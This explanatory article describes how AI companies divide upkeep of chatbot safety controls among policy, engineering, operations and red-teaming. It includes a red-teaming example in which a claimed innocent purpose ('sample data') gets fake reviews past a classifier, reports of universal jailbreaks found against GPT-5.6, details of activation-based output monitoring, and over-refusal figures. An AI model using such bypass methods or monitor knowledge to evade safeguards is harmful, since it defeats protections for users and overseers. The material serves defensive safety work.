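# Keeping an AI product's content safety controls current: how engineering, policy, operations and red-teaming divide the work

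## What the safety controls are and why they go out of date

A chatbot can produce almost any text a user asks for, including harmful text such as instructions for a weapon or encouragement to someone who is thinking about suicide. Companies that sell chatbots therefore use safety controls, which are the rules, model behaviours, filters and procedures meant to stop an AI product from producing or assisting with harmful content. These controls become less accurate over time. A filter that engineers tuned in spring may miss a lot of harmful content by autumn if the company has since replaced the model, added a tool and attracted younger users. Companies have to keep updating their controls, and they divide this work among people who write rules, people who build systems, people who judge cases and people who attack the product to find its faults.

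Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Both publish system cards, safety documents that accompany new models. Most of the available test figures are therefore companies' measurements of their own products.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for fifty reviews of a restaurant, each in the voice of a different customer. The same wording could come from the restaurant's owner, who plans to post the reviews as real ones, or from a programmer who needs filler text to test a review website.

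The usage policy is the set of written rules, in place before a request arrives, on what users may do with the product and what it may produce. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids fake reviews that mislead people about their origin, so the restaurant owner breaks the rule and the programmer does not. A policy defines what counts as a violation but does not prevent one by itself, and the other controls are attempts to apply it.

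The product adds a system prompt to each user's request. This is a set of standing instructions that the company writes and can edit without retraining the model. Safety instructions in the prompt measurably reduce harmful replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, reports that 94.67% of replies to harmful requests were harmless without a system prompt, compared with 99.53% with the prompt Anthropic uses on claude.ai.

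An input classifier reads the request too. A classifier is a model that scores a prompt, reply or account for a given type of violation. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic builds its classifiers from versions of Claude and can run several at once, each checking for a particular harm. If the spam classifier flags the fifty reviews, the system can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the model from replying at all. The product also computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each uploaded image and compares it with the hashes of known child sexual abuse material.

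The model then answers or declines. Trained refusals are habits that developers instil during training. The name is a little misleading, because developers often want something other than a flat no. For example, Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organisation, so that Claude would respond with some nuance to people who mention self-harm instead of shutting the conversation down. A well-trained model might respond to the restaurant request by asking what the reviews are for.

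An output classifier checks the reply while the model is still writing it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how this works for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical weapons. On the two larger models of the GPT-5.6 family, a classifier monitors activations, the numerical patterns inside the model as it generates text. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check examines the text, then blocks the reply or lets it resume. In all conversations, a fast classifier also picks out messages on these subjects and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which sorts each reply against a list of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. A reply containing fifty restaurant reviews would not trigger most of these checks, because OpenAI reserves them for the gravest harms.

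Enforcement means action on a reply or an account, such as blocking, warning or banning. Action on accounts usually needs more evidence than one request can give. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, explains that trained staff read a flagged conversation in context and consider the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate the case to someone with more authority or expertise. Users can appeal. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists milder measures, including warnings and limits on sharing. Anthropic states in its policy that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

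The company detects some misuse only later, when it monitors its traffic in bulk. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, which can expose an account whose requests look innocent one at a time. Its investigators also look for unusual spikes in account activity and watch hacker forums. If our restaurant owner is ordering reviews for two hundred restaurants, the company will probably find out through this monitoring. The owner will have received the reviews long before then, but the company can still close the account and improve its classifiers.

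### Recall, precision and the other basic measures

A classifier gives a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more dishonest restaurant owners but also stops more honest programmers. Recall measures the share of real violations that a control catches, and precision measures the share of flagged cases that are real violations.

OpenAI reports that its layered monitoring for GPT-5.6 had a recall of 94.8% on a biology test and 80.6% on a cybersecurity test. The tests used difficult and partly artificial examples, so these figures do not show what share the system catches in ordinary use. They are also hard to interpret without precision figures, which OpenAI does not give alongside them, because a system that flagged every message would have perfect recall. Anthropic has openly accepted that its classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1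 will block some benign uses, because the model is more capable at cyberattacks than its predecessor and Anthropic therefore set a wider safety margin.

Over-refusal means that the product refuses a request the policy allows, as when the programmer gets no filler text. The system prompt that made Fable 5.1's replies safer also raised its refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 0.34%. Anthropic ran that test without the classifiers it adds in the finished product, so the 0.34% leaves out any harmless requests that a classifier would have blocked. A classifier with low precision doesn't always cause over-refusal. If it only queues cases for human review, it can often be wrong without causing any refusals, though it will waste reviewers' time.

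Prevalence is the share of all conversations that violate the policy, whether or not anyone caught them. It is the hardest of these quantities to measure because the company's enforcement records contain only the violations its controls found. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the final reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. It forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. This forecast is narrower than prevalence because it counts single replies by the model and excludes what users write.

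### Five causes of decay

A new model can behave worse in an area that nobody meant to change. On OpenAI's gore test, where higher is better, GPT-5.5 scored 0.800 and the three GPT-5.6 models scored 0.708, 0.600 and 0.585, while most other categories held roughly steady. The drop is large, but OpenAI built the test from cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the scores don't show how often the models fail in everyday use. The classifiers that read activations also need separate training for each model, because activation patterns differ between models.

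A fix made for one model can still be needed for its successor. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reported that replies about suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects. Anthropic addressed this mainly by editing the system prompt on claude.ai and left the deeper repair to the training of later models. In September, Anthropic tested the successor, Fable 5.1, in long simulated conversations on the same subject. Without the system prompt, it responded appropriately in 60% of them, against 58% for Fable 5, a difference well inside the margin of error. With the prompt, it reached 94%, so its performance evidently still depended heavily on the prompt. A deployer, meaning a company that builds a product on a model from another company (the provider), does not automatically get the provider's fix if it writes its own system prompt.

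**A new feature** can make safety controls out of date. Anthropic's computer-use tool lets Claude operate a computer. While testing it before launch, Anthropic found that it could help people produce and distribute spam. In response, Anthropic added new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. Companies also keep adding features after a model's main safety review. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and had to add an appendix on 29 September for "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model.

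**People find new ways around the controls.** A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get past a model's refusals, and a universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, attacked GPT-5.6's controls in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the specific weaknesses, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Real attackers would probably need longer, because the institute's testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact policy wording.

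**Changed users or events.** Ahead of the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, to find out when Claude might give voters outdated information. It then added a banner that sent them to TurboVote, a source of current voting information. A change in who uses the product can also make controls out of date. OpenAI trains its model not to engage in romantic role-play with users it knows or predicts to be under 18. Controls tuned on adult conversations would misjudge more cases as teenagers joined, even if the policy stayed the same.

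A control that was adequate in every market can become inadequate in one of them on the day a new law takes effect. OpenAI now points users to separate compliance pages for the online safety acts of Britain and Australia and for Brazil's digital statute for children and adolescents. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) lists regulatory developments among the reasons for rewriting its rules.

The tests that should reveal these problems also go out of date. OpenAI moved to harder prompts because its models were scoring close to the maximum on the older ones. In September, Anthropic replaced its tests for covert influence campaigns with a broader set that counts partial help as harmful. Both changes seem sensible, but scores from before and after such a change are hard to compare, which makes a slow decline in the controls easier to miss.

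### Four functions and their origins

Four functions share the upkeep. Policy writes the rules, which in the restaurant case settle whether sample reviews are allowed and what separates them from fake ones. Engineering builds the trained model, the classifiers and the software that pauses a reply. Operations decides individual cases, such as which owner gets a warning and which gets a ban. Red-teaming deliberately tries to make the product fail and demonstrates faults so that colleagues can fix them. A red-teamer might show that the words "sample data" get fake reviews past the classifier nine times in ten.

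A function does not have to be its own department. Anthropic places several of them in one team, and OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists legal, communications and customer-support staff among those who may have to help when a new risk appears.

Policy and operations descend mostly from trust and safety, the branch of social media companies that wrote rules for users' posts, employed moderators to apply them and heard appeals. Blocklists and hash-matching also came from trust and safety, almost unchanged. Red-teaming takes its name from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. Many of its methods come from computer security, where firms invite outsiders to break in and pay them for the flaws they report. OpenAI runs such a bounty programme. Engineering inherited the older platforms' spam filters, but its methods for shaping the model come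 from machine-learning research on safety. One is the reward model, which scores candidate replies during training so that the chatbot learns to prefer the better ones.

Moderation methods inherited from social networks fit chatbots imperfectly, because a social network judges what its users write, while a chatbot company controls the model that produces the text. Unlike moderators, the company can retrain the model, instruct it before it begins or stop it mid-sentence. Faults are also more uniform, because the same model serves millions of people. A jailbreak that works for one user will often work for the next, and a single update can change the product's behaviour everywhere at once.

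Anyone who sees a public post can report it, but a private chat usually has only one reader, who may be the person who wanted the harmful text. OpenAI accepts user reports, and it still uses the older kind of moderation in places where people publish things, such as its forums and its store of customised chatbots. Inside private chats, it has to rely more on automated detection.

The harm often happens outside the chatbot. Fifty invented reviews mislead diners only once the restaurant owner posts them on another company's website. The chatbot company may never see them there, so its staff have to judge from the conversation alone what the user is going to do.

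## Who decides, who builds, who handles cases and who tests

Most changes to a safety control affect all four functions. If an engineer lowers the threshold on a spam classifier, operations staff get a longer queue, the product refuses more programmers who want sample reviews for honest purposes, and the policy team has to explain whether those refusals were right. Each group has a reasonable claim to the decision. Companies can settle such claims by assigning decision rights, which give a named role the recognised authority to make a given decision. Where nobody has assigned one, the decision tends to fall to whoever can edit the settings.

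### Decision rights for eight recurring decisions

The table is a proposal and does not describe any particular company. Its head of safety is an executive whose pay and promotion do not depend on launch dates or revenue. A harm lead is the policy specialist in charge of one subject, such as fraud or self-harm.

| Decision | Who decides | Who does the work | Who must be consulted | Who can block it |
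|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a rule | Head of policy | Policy writers | Engineering, operations, red team, legal | Legal, if the rule would be unlawful |
| Move a threshold | Harm lead | Engineers | Operations, product | Head of operations, if reviewers could not handle the queue |
| Ban an account | Trained reviewer; senior reviewer for business customers | Operations | Harm lead, if the rule is unclear | Nobody beforehand; an appeals reviewer can reverse it |
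| Refer a case to police | Senior operations manager on duty | Investigators | Legal, a specialist in assessing threats | Legal, only if disclosure would be unlawful |
| Approve a release | Product executive | Engineers, red-teamers | Policy, operations, legal | Head of safety; the chief executive can overrule in writing, with a copy to the board |
| Withdraw a feature | Incident lead on duty for three days, then the product executive | Engineers | Operations, communications | Nobody during the three days; then the head of safety can block its return |
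| Accept a known risk | Product executive, in writing, with an expiry date | Red-teamers and engineers, who describe the risk | Policy, operations, legal | Head of safety, as for a release |
| Close a red-team finding | The red-teamer who reported it, after a retest | Engineers | Harm lead, if the rule is unclear | Head of red-teaming |

The table gives engineers a say, but no veto, over rules that no classifier can apply, because some rules are worth having even when the company can enforce them only after a complaint. The ban on fake reviews is partly like this, since whether a user breaks it depends on what they do with the text later. Engineers should still tell the head of policy in advance how much of the forbidden behaviour they expect to catch.

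The harm lead should choose the classifier's threshold, even though engineers know how its scores are distributed and can change the setting in minutes. Suppose the product gets 500 dishonest requests for reviews a day among many honest ones. At a high threshold the classifier flags 400 requests, of which 300 are dishonest, so recall is 60% and precision is 75%. At a lower threshold it flags 900, of which 450 are dishonest, so recall rises to 90% and precision falls to 50%. The lower threshold would stop another 150 dishonest requests but obstruct another 350 honest ones. Engineers can supply these numbers, but choosing between the thresholds depends on how bad fake reviews are, which the harm lead must judge. During an attack, an engineer on call should be able to lower the threshold at once, provided the harm lead confirms or reverses the change the next day. The head of operations can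 block a change because, if a person reviews every flagged case, the lower threshold more than doubles the reviewers' work.

The table gives sales staff no role in deciding whether to ban a large business customer. They will want one, but they have a stake in keeping the customer and usually know little about the violation. These cases go to a senior reviewer because banning one business can cut off thousands of people who did nothing wrong.

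Legal departments often want final say over police referrals, which can expose the company to privacy complaints. Failing to alert police can also do harm, mostly to people outside the company, as OpenAI's decision not to alert them before the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada showed. The table therefore limits the legal veto to unlawful disclosures and names one manager who must decide, so that even a long discussion ends in a decision.

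Releases are the most disputed row. The product executive decides because somebody has to answer for the product as a whole, including the consequences of delay. The head of safety can block a release, because someone who could only advise would lose most arguments against a fixed launch date. The chief executive can overrule the block but has to sign for it. A block also has to bind partners, because an internal board can't hold back a release if another company already has the model and no contract makes it wait. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, former employee Rosie Campbell testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model (summarised in Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches*,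 2026).

Withdrawing a feature needs less authority than launching one, because the company can switch it back on if the alarm was false. Three days is an arbitrary limit, but some limit is necessary because people come to depend on features, and an incident lead is poorly placed to weigh that.

If the product executive has to sign to accept a known risk, and sign again when the acceptance expires, the person who controls the budget remains responsible for the unrepaired fault. The safety team understands these risks best, which is a reason to let it accept them, but the executive would then have little reason to pay for a repair.

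A retest by the red-teamer who found a fault is a better check than letting the engineers close the finding themselves. The engineers usually know exactly what they changed, but they may have fixed only the wording quoted in the report. Red-teamers can come under pressure to sign off before a launch, and a red-teamer who never signs off is also a problem. If the engineers think the remaining weakness is tolerable, they should ask the product executive to accept it as a known risk.

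### Handovers between the functions

Decision rights specify who makes each decision, but information gets lost between decisions, when work passes from one function to another. The case of the restaurant owner's fake reviews illustrates this.

For example, a red-teamer who gets fake reviews past the classifier by using the words "sample data" should give the engineers the exact prompt, the model version, the system prompt, and a count of how many attempts she made and how many succeeded. A screenshot of one success is much less useful. The model's replies vary, so an engineer who tries the prompt once and gets a refusal may wrongly conclude that the fault is gone.

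The engineers could also take the report too literally and block the phrase "sample data", after which the next user writes "placeholder text". To prevent this, the red-teamer needs to describe the general method, which is to claim an innocent purpose, and supply perhaps twenty variants. The engineers can train on some and keep the rest for the retest. Afterwards the variants should become regression tests, which somebody reruns after each change to see whether an old fault has returned. This step is easy to miss because the red-teamer has moved on to another fault, the engineer has closed the ticket, and neither may see the tests as their responsibility.

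Honest programmers also ask for sample data, so the engineers need the harm lead to explain how those requests differ from dishonest ones. She should give them a written definition with labelled examples, including requests that look like violations but aren't. If she leaves out the reason for the rule, the labels can mislead. For instance, most of the dishonest examples may be five-star reviews, and a classifier trained on them may learn to flag enthusiasm.

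Reviewers need the same rule written as working instructions. At OpenAI, some reviewers are employees and others work for outsourcing firms, according to the company's job advertisement *Operations Enablement Program Manager, User Safety & Risk Operations*. The manager's duties include forecasting how many reviewers the company will need, setting escalation paths for the outsourcing firms, and preparing review teams for launches. A review team can prepare only if the product team tells it early what the new feature does, how many cases to expect and in which languages. Otherwise, the queue grows on launch day and reviewers apply old instructions that don't cover the feature.

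Information also has to get back from reviewers to the people who write rules and build classifiers. The most useful information comes from successful appeals, cases on which two reviewers disagreed, and tricks that nobody had seen before. The manager in OpenAI's advertisement would create "feedback loops" that carry what reviewers learn into policy, detection and tools. OpenAI describes the job as the first of its kind in the group and wants someone used to places where "ownership models" are still unsettled, so probably no single person was responsible for passing this information back at the time of the advertisement. A company can work for a long time without such a person, because reviewers can still decide each case correctly. However, their decisions about fake reviews, for example, will not improve the classifier until someone turns them into labelled examples.

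The slowest handover is to the people who train the model. Anthropic's safeguards staff work with separate fine-tuning teams, who adjust a model's behaviour after its main training. When tests or classifiers find harmful replies, the two groups can update the reward models used in training or edit the system prompt of the model already in use. The prompt is much quicker to change, but a good edit makes the underlying fault look less urgent, as may have happened with Claude Fable 5's replies on suicide and self-harm. Someone therefore needs to be responsible for the training fix and follow up on it when the next training run begins.

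### How three companies arrange the work

Anthropic has one Safeguards team with specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, so a finding can reach the policy writer and the classifier engineer on the same day. They all describe harm along five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. Anthropic says these dimensions are for guiding discussion and don't assign formal grades, but they at least give policy writers and engineers the same vocabulary. The team also brings in outside experts on subjects such as terrorism and child safety, tests the model on the problems they raise, and uses the results in its policies, training and detection systems.

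A single team has a weakness too, because a tester who finds a problem with a classifier may report it first to a manager who is also responsible for that classifier. Model training is still outside the team, so that boundary remains.

OpenAI has more separate groups. Zico Kolter, the board member who chairs its safety and security committee, described them at the Musk trial, and Hayden Field reported his testimony for The Verge in *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). Kolter listed a safety systems team for guardrails and evaluations, a preparedness team for the most severe risks, an alignment team that helps train models, a model policy team, and other teams that focus on investigations. The roughly 200 people Field reports cover much more than content safety, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people keep filters and rules up to date.

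The model policy team writes the model spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. A separate product policy team writes the rules for how people may use the products. This division makes sense because one document guides a model and the other binds customers, but it adds another handover between teams. If product policy tightened the rule on fake reviews and the model spec stayed the same, the model could keep writing text that reviewers would ban the user for.

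At Google, one organisation builds the models and others build most of the products that use them. In *Building for our AI future*, an April 2024 note to staff, chief executive Sundar Pichai put model-building into Google DeepMind and gave product groups single points of access to the models. He also moved the responsible-AI teams from the research division to DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently joined the central trust and safety team, where Google was investing more in testing. Google is something like a provider and a deployer inside one company. DeepMind can improve a model's refusals for every product at once, but a team building a feature for children has to judge whether those refusals suit children. Pichai said Google was standardising its launch requirements for AI features, which should help if every product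 group applies them.

### Two reorganisations in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a joint head of research and safety, Mia Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, reported for Wired that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving after the reorganisation, which was meant to integrate safety with research. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

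Chief research officer Mark Chen explained the change in a memo to staff. He wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. A safety team that first sees a model two weeks before launch can add a filter, but it has probably missed the chance to influence training.

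Critics looked at who safety reports to. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, by the newsletter writer aidatumpoint, pointed out that Glaese reports to Chen, so safety now answers to the executive in charge of research. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) noted that OpenAI had placed safety under a research lead for the second time in less than two years.

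The preparedness team changed as well, though accounts differ on how much. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. OpenAI denied this in a statement quoted in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. In both accounts, separate people are responsible for separate subjects. Constantin worries that no single team now has a view of all the risks. That could matter for content safety too, because a user who gets around the controls on one subject has often found a method that works on others.

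Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several senior people who left at around the same time: Heidecke, chief futurist Joshua Achiam, former safety team leader Sandhini Agarwal and head of ethics Chloé Bakalar. Whatever their reasons, departures on this scale are a good argument for attaching decision rights to roles and writing down accepted risks. Otherwise a successor may not know that a risk exists or who accepted it.

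In late August, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team of about 90 people to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the wider reorganisation to early September. The responsibility team tests models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. It is only one of Google's safety teams, so its size is not comparable with OpenAI's 200.

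Staff feared that they would lose independence and see less of what the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, were doing, and that they would then struggle to ask the right research questions. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on the Journal's report, some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

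In 2022 Google moved Responsible Innovation, a small team that reviewed projects for ethical problems, into the compliance unit of global affairs. Google said this would centralise governance across its products. According to Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, some members had a similar worry, that the team would end up protecting Google more than its customers.

### Closeness or independence

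The case for placing safety staff beside model developers is that they can examine the model directly and learn about a change while it is still easy to alter. However, people find it hard to report bad news to someone whose bonus or launch date depends on good news, which is the case for keeping safety staff independent. Both claims are plausible, but the direct evidence from 2026 consists mainly of executives' reasons and employees' fears. Reporters recorded most of these within days of each move, before anyone could have measured an effect.

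OpenAI moved safety closer to research and gave up some separation from it. Google moved its team away from the model developers, which might have made the team more independent of them, but put it in a lobbying division. That division has to persuade governments that the company's products are safe, and a report that they are not makes its work harder. Staff complained that they would lose both access and independence. If they are right, the move has the drawbacks of distance without its main benefit. Google answered that responsibility teams work better side by side, which addresses coordination among those teams but not their access to the developers.

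Freedom to report bad news also includes being able to speak outside the company. Two months after the planned move, Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth About AI*, reported growing frustration among DeepMind employees in London over legally binding limits on what they may say. Discussion inside the company can still be frank under such limits, but they make it more important that somebody inside has the power to act on what staff say.

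OpenAI kept developing an "adult mode", which would allow sexual content in ChatGPT, after its outside advisers objected, so independence alone did not give them the power to stop it. OpenAI had briefed its advisory council on wellbeing and AI, a group of eight outside researchers and experts, in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that they opposed the plan unanimously. They argued that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways in, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* recounts. At one point OpenAI's age checks were mistaking under-age users for adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

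The council was independent and its members spoke plainly, but it had no right to block the launch. OpenAI could have given its advice some force by setting a condition in advance, for example that the feature would not launch until the error rate for minors fell below a stated figure. An executive who wanted to go ahead anyway would then have had to accept the risk in their own name.

Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president who led product policy at OpenAI, told colleagues that she opposed adult mode. OpenAI fired her in early January, after a leave of absence, on the ground that she had discriminated against a male employee. She told the Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false". Futurism reports that OpenAI denied any link between her departure and the concerns she had raised. Outsiders can't tell from these statements why she lost her job, so the case doesn't prove retaliation.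 It could still discourage colleagues from raising objections, because those who don't know the facts see only that a senior critic of the feature has gone. A company can reduce that effect by having someone outside the product's chain of command review the dismissal of anyone who recently objected to a launch.

The adult-mode case suggests that access, reporting lines and the power to block are separate matters. A red-teamer can sit with the developers and use their tools every day while someone outside research sets her pay and hears her complaints. She then has the access that Chen wanted for safety staff, and the developers' manager cannot punish her for a bad result. But she has two groups to satisfy, and she may still come to share the developers' enthusiasm for the launch.

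### The three lines of defence

Banks and other large firms combine closeness with independence through a standard model called the three lines of defence. In the version published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the first line provides the product and manages its risks. The second line gives expert help with those risks, and monitors and challenges the first. Both are part of management. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management, checks the work of the first two and reports to the board.

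*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how AI companies could use the three lines model. The paper covers AI risk in general, but its scheme fits content safety well. The first line starts with the managers of individual products or, in research laboratories, the leaders of research projects. They identify risks with tools such as incident databases and wargames, look for weaknesses by attacking their own systems, and reduce the risks by retraining the AI model or limiting access to it. They also report the remaining risk to their superiors. Above them, responsibility passes to middle managers and then to the executive in charge of product development or research. A chief risk officer reports separately to the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

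The four functions only partly fit this scheme. Engineers belong to the first line, and so do most operations staff, because deciding cases is part of running the product. Policy staff belong to two lines because they design controls when they write rules and act as challengers when they object to a launch. Red-teamers are challengers too, but only if they can report a fault to someone other than the manager who has to fix it. Internal auditors would do none of this daily work, but they might rerun the attacks from a sample of closed findings or look for accepted risks that have passed their expiry dates.

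Under this scheme, OpenAI's July change looks questionable, because the chief research officer is now in charge of both the people who build models and many of the people who challenge them. Kolter's board committee still oversees safety, but directors depend heavily on what management tells them.

Schuett also reports the main objections to the model. Product managers have historically had incentives to put profit first, and the model does not change those incentives. The staff who are supposed to challenge them often work too closely with them or lack the expertise to argue with them. The quality of an audit depends on the individual auditor. Extra layers take time and money, which is a concern for a company that releases models as often as OpenAI does. They can also create false security, because people in each layer may assume that another layer has checked. Naming one decider for each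 row of the table is partly a response to that problem.

Challengers may also fail to realise that they see only what the product team chooses to show them. Independence is therefore weak without access, and Google's staff were right to worry about how much they could see of Gemini's development as well as where they sat in the organisation. At a minimum, challengers need to be able to query the model and read the enforcement data without the product team's permission.

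The model is widely used, but the evidence that it works is poor. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said that their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of chief audit executives at 37 German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units in the same company. Perceived risk may differ from actual risk, and none of these firms ran a chatbot. Schuett regards the financial scandals that the model failed to prevent as weak evidence against it, and its lasting popularity as weak evidence in its favour. In 2022 he saw no sign that the big technology companies or AI laboratories had adopted it, although the big companies did have internal auditors.

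The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires very large online platforms to keep a compliance function independent of their operations. For a company free to choose, internal audit is probably the easiest part of the model to try first. Two auditors could retest twenty closed findings each quarter without delaying any launches, and they would soon learn how many of the faults had actually been fixed.

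## Policy: writing rules that people and machines can apply

In November 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbade "exposing minors to age-inappropriate content, such as graphic self-harm". Most customers will understand that rule, but a reviewer with two hundred cases to get through also needs a definition of "graphic", and so does a classifier. The policy team writes a more detailed version of the rule that both can apply to particular conversations, and keeps it up to date.

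### From a complaint to a dated rule

Suppose a mother complains to a chatbot company. Her daughter had told the chatbot she was writing a novel about a girl who injures herself. Over an hour, the daughter's questions moved from the character's feelings to what the character would use and how she would hide the marks. The chatbot answered all of them.

The policy writer first has to work out what went wrong. Fiction about self-harm is legitimate, and a ban would shut out novelists as well as teenagers writing about their own recovery. The danger came from details a reader could copy and from the advice on hiding injuries, both of which would be just as dangerous outside a story. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a similar start at OpenAI, which maps the types of possible harm, begins to measure them, asks outside clinicians to check its definitions,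 changes the model and then measures again.

A first draft of the definition might be "The product must not give details that would help someone injure themselves or hide an injury, even in fiction." Reviewers can apply this wording without deciding whether the user is really a novelist, which nobody can know from reading the conversation. Some rules, including the one on fake reviews, have to depend on intent, but reviewers will be more consistent when they can decide from the text alone.

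The writer then adds examples, especially hard ones:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A scene in which a sister discovers the character's scars | Allowed | It shows the injury and its effect on the family, but no method |
| The same scene, with what the character used and how | Forbidden | A reader could copy it |
| Dialogue in which the character tells a friend how she hides the marks | Forbidden | The advice works outside the story too |
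| A recovery memoir that names a method in half a sentence | Allowed | It doesn't explain the method |
| How a character should clean and dress a wound | Allowed, with an offer of support | First aid reduces harm, and the user may be describing herself |
| A harmless scene, from a user who said earlier that she wanted to hurt herself | Pause the story and respond to her | The earlier message changes what the request may mean |

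Clinicians should check the last three decisions, which a policy writer could easily get wrong. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with ROOST, an organisation that makes open-source safety tools, gives drafting advice that would also suit rules for people. Writers should include short examples of both allowed and prohibited content, avoid words such as "generally", and state which rule takes priority when two conflict. In this case, the ban on methods has to override the permission for fiction.

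The team uses a separate reference set to test whether people and classifiers have learned the rule from the examples. It might collect 300 conversations and have clinicians and senior reviewers label them independently before settling their differences. The team has to search for relevant cases, use old appeals and write some examples itself, because a random sample would contain too few. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so 10,000 random messages would include about five. Because the set isn't a random sample, the team can use it to measure how well a classifier handles difficult cases but not how common those cases are.

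Reviewers need the rule written as a series of questions. Does the reply name a method? Would a reader learn how to use it? Does the reply help someone hide an injury? Has the user said anything about herself? The instructions should also specify how much of the conversation to read and when to pass the case to a clinician or to the manager who decides on police referrals.

Because the model has to write a reply, not just choose a label as a reviewer does, its instructions might tell it to write the scene without the method, and to step out of the story if the user seems to be describing herself. OpenAI calls its detailed guides of this kind "taxonomies". They describe the features of sensitive conversations and give examples of good and bad replies. OpenAI uses them to train its models and to measure the results.

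All these documents should carry the same version number and start date, the reason for the latest change and the name of the person who approved it. Each stored decision should record which version the reviewer used, so that someone hearing an appeal in June can judge a March ban by the rule in force in March. For rules that a model reads, *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change in wording and the reason for it. The Spotify researchers who wrote the paper also worry that documenting every minor edit would be a burden. To reduce that work, version-control software can save the edits automatically, and the team can explain only those that change a decision in the reference set.

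### What disagreement between reviewers reveals

Before the rule takes effect, two reviewers should label the same cases without conferring. Suppose they label 100 conversations, and both choose "violates" in 20 and "allowed" in 60. They disagree on the other 20, with each reviewer choosing "violates" in ten. Their agreement rate is 80 out of 100, or 0.80.

They would have agreed on some of these by luck. Each reviewer chose "violates" 30 times and "allowed" 70 times. Two people choosing labels at random in those proportions would both say "violates" in 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of cases and both say "allowed" in 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, which makes 0.58 in total. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the reviewers' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

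kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance matters a great deal when violations are rare. If the reviewers had agreed on "violates" in only two cases and on "allowed" in 78, with the same 20 disagreements, agreement would still have been 80%, but kappa would have been about 0.05.

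The policy team should now read the 20 disputed cases. Perhaps four are slips, in which a reviewer missed a sentence, and the remedy is training or a lighter workload. Perhaps twelve involve scenes that name an object without describing its use, and each reviewer was inconsistent about these. That points to a fault in the rule, because "details that would help" doesn't settle whether a name counts as a detail. The policy writer proposes an answer, adds one example that the rule allows and one that it prohibits, and asks two new reviewers to label a new batch, because the original pair might just remember the discussion if they labelled the old cases again.

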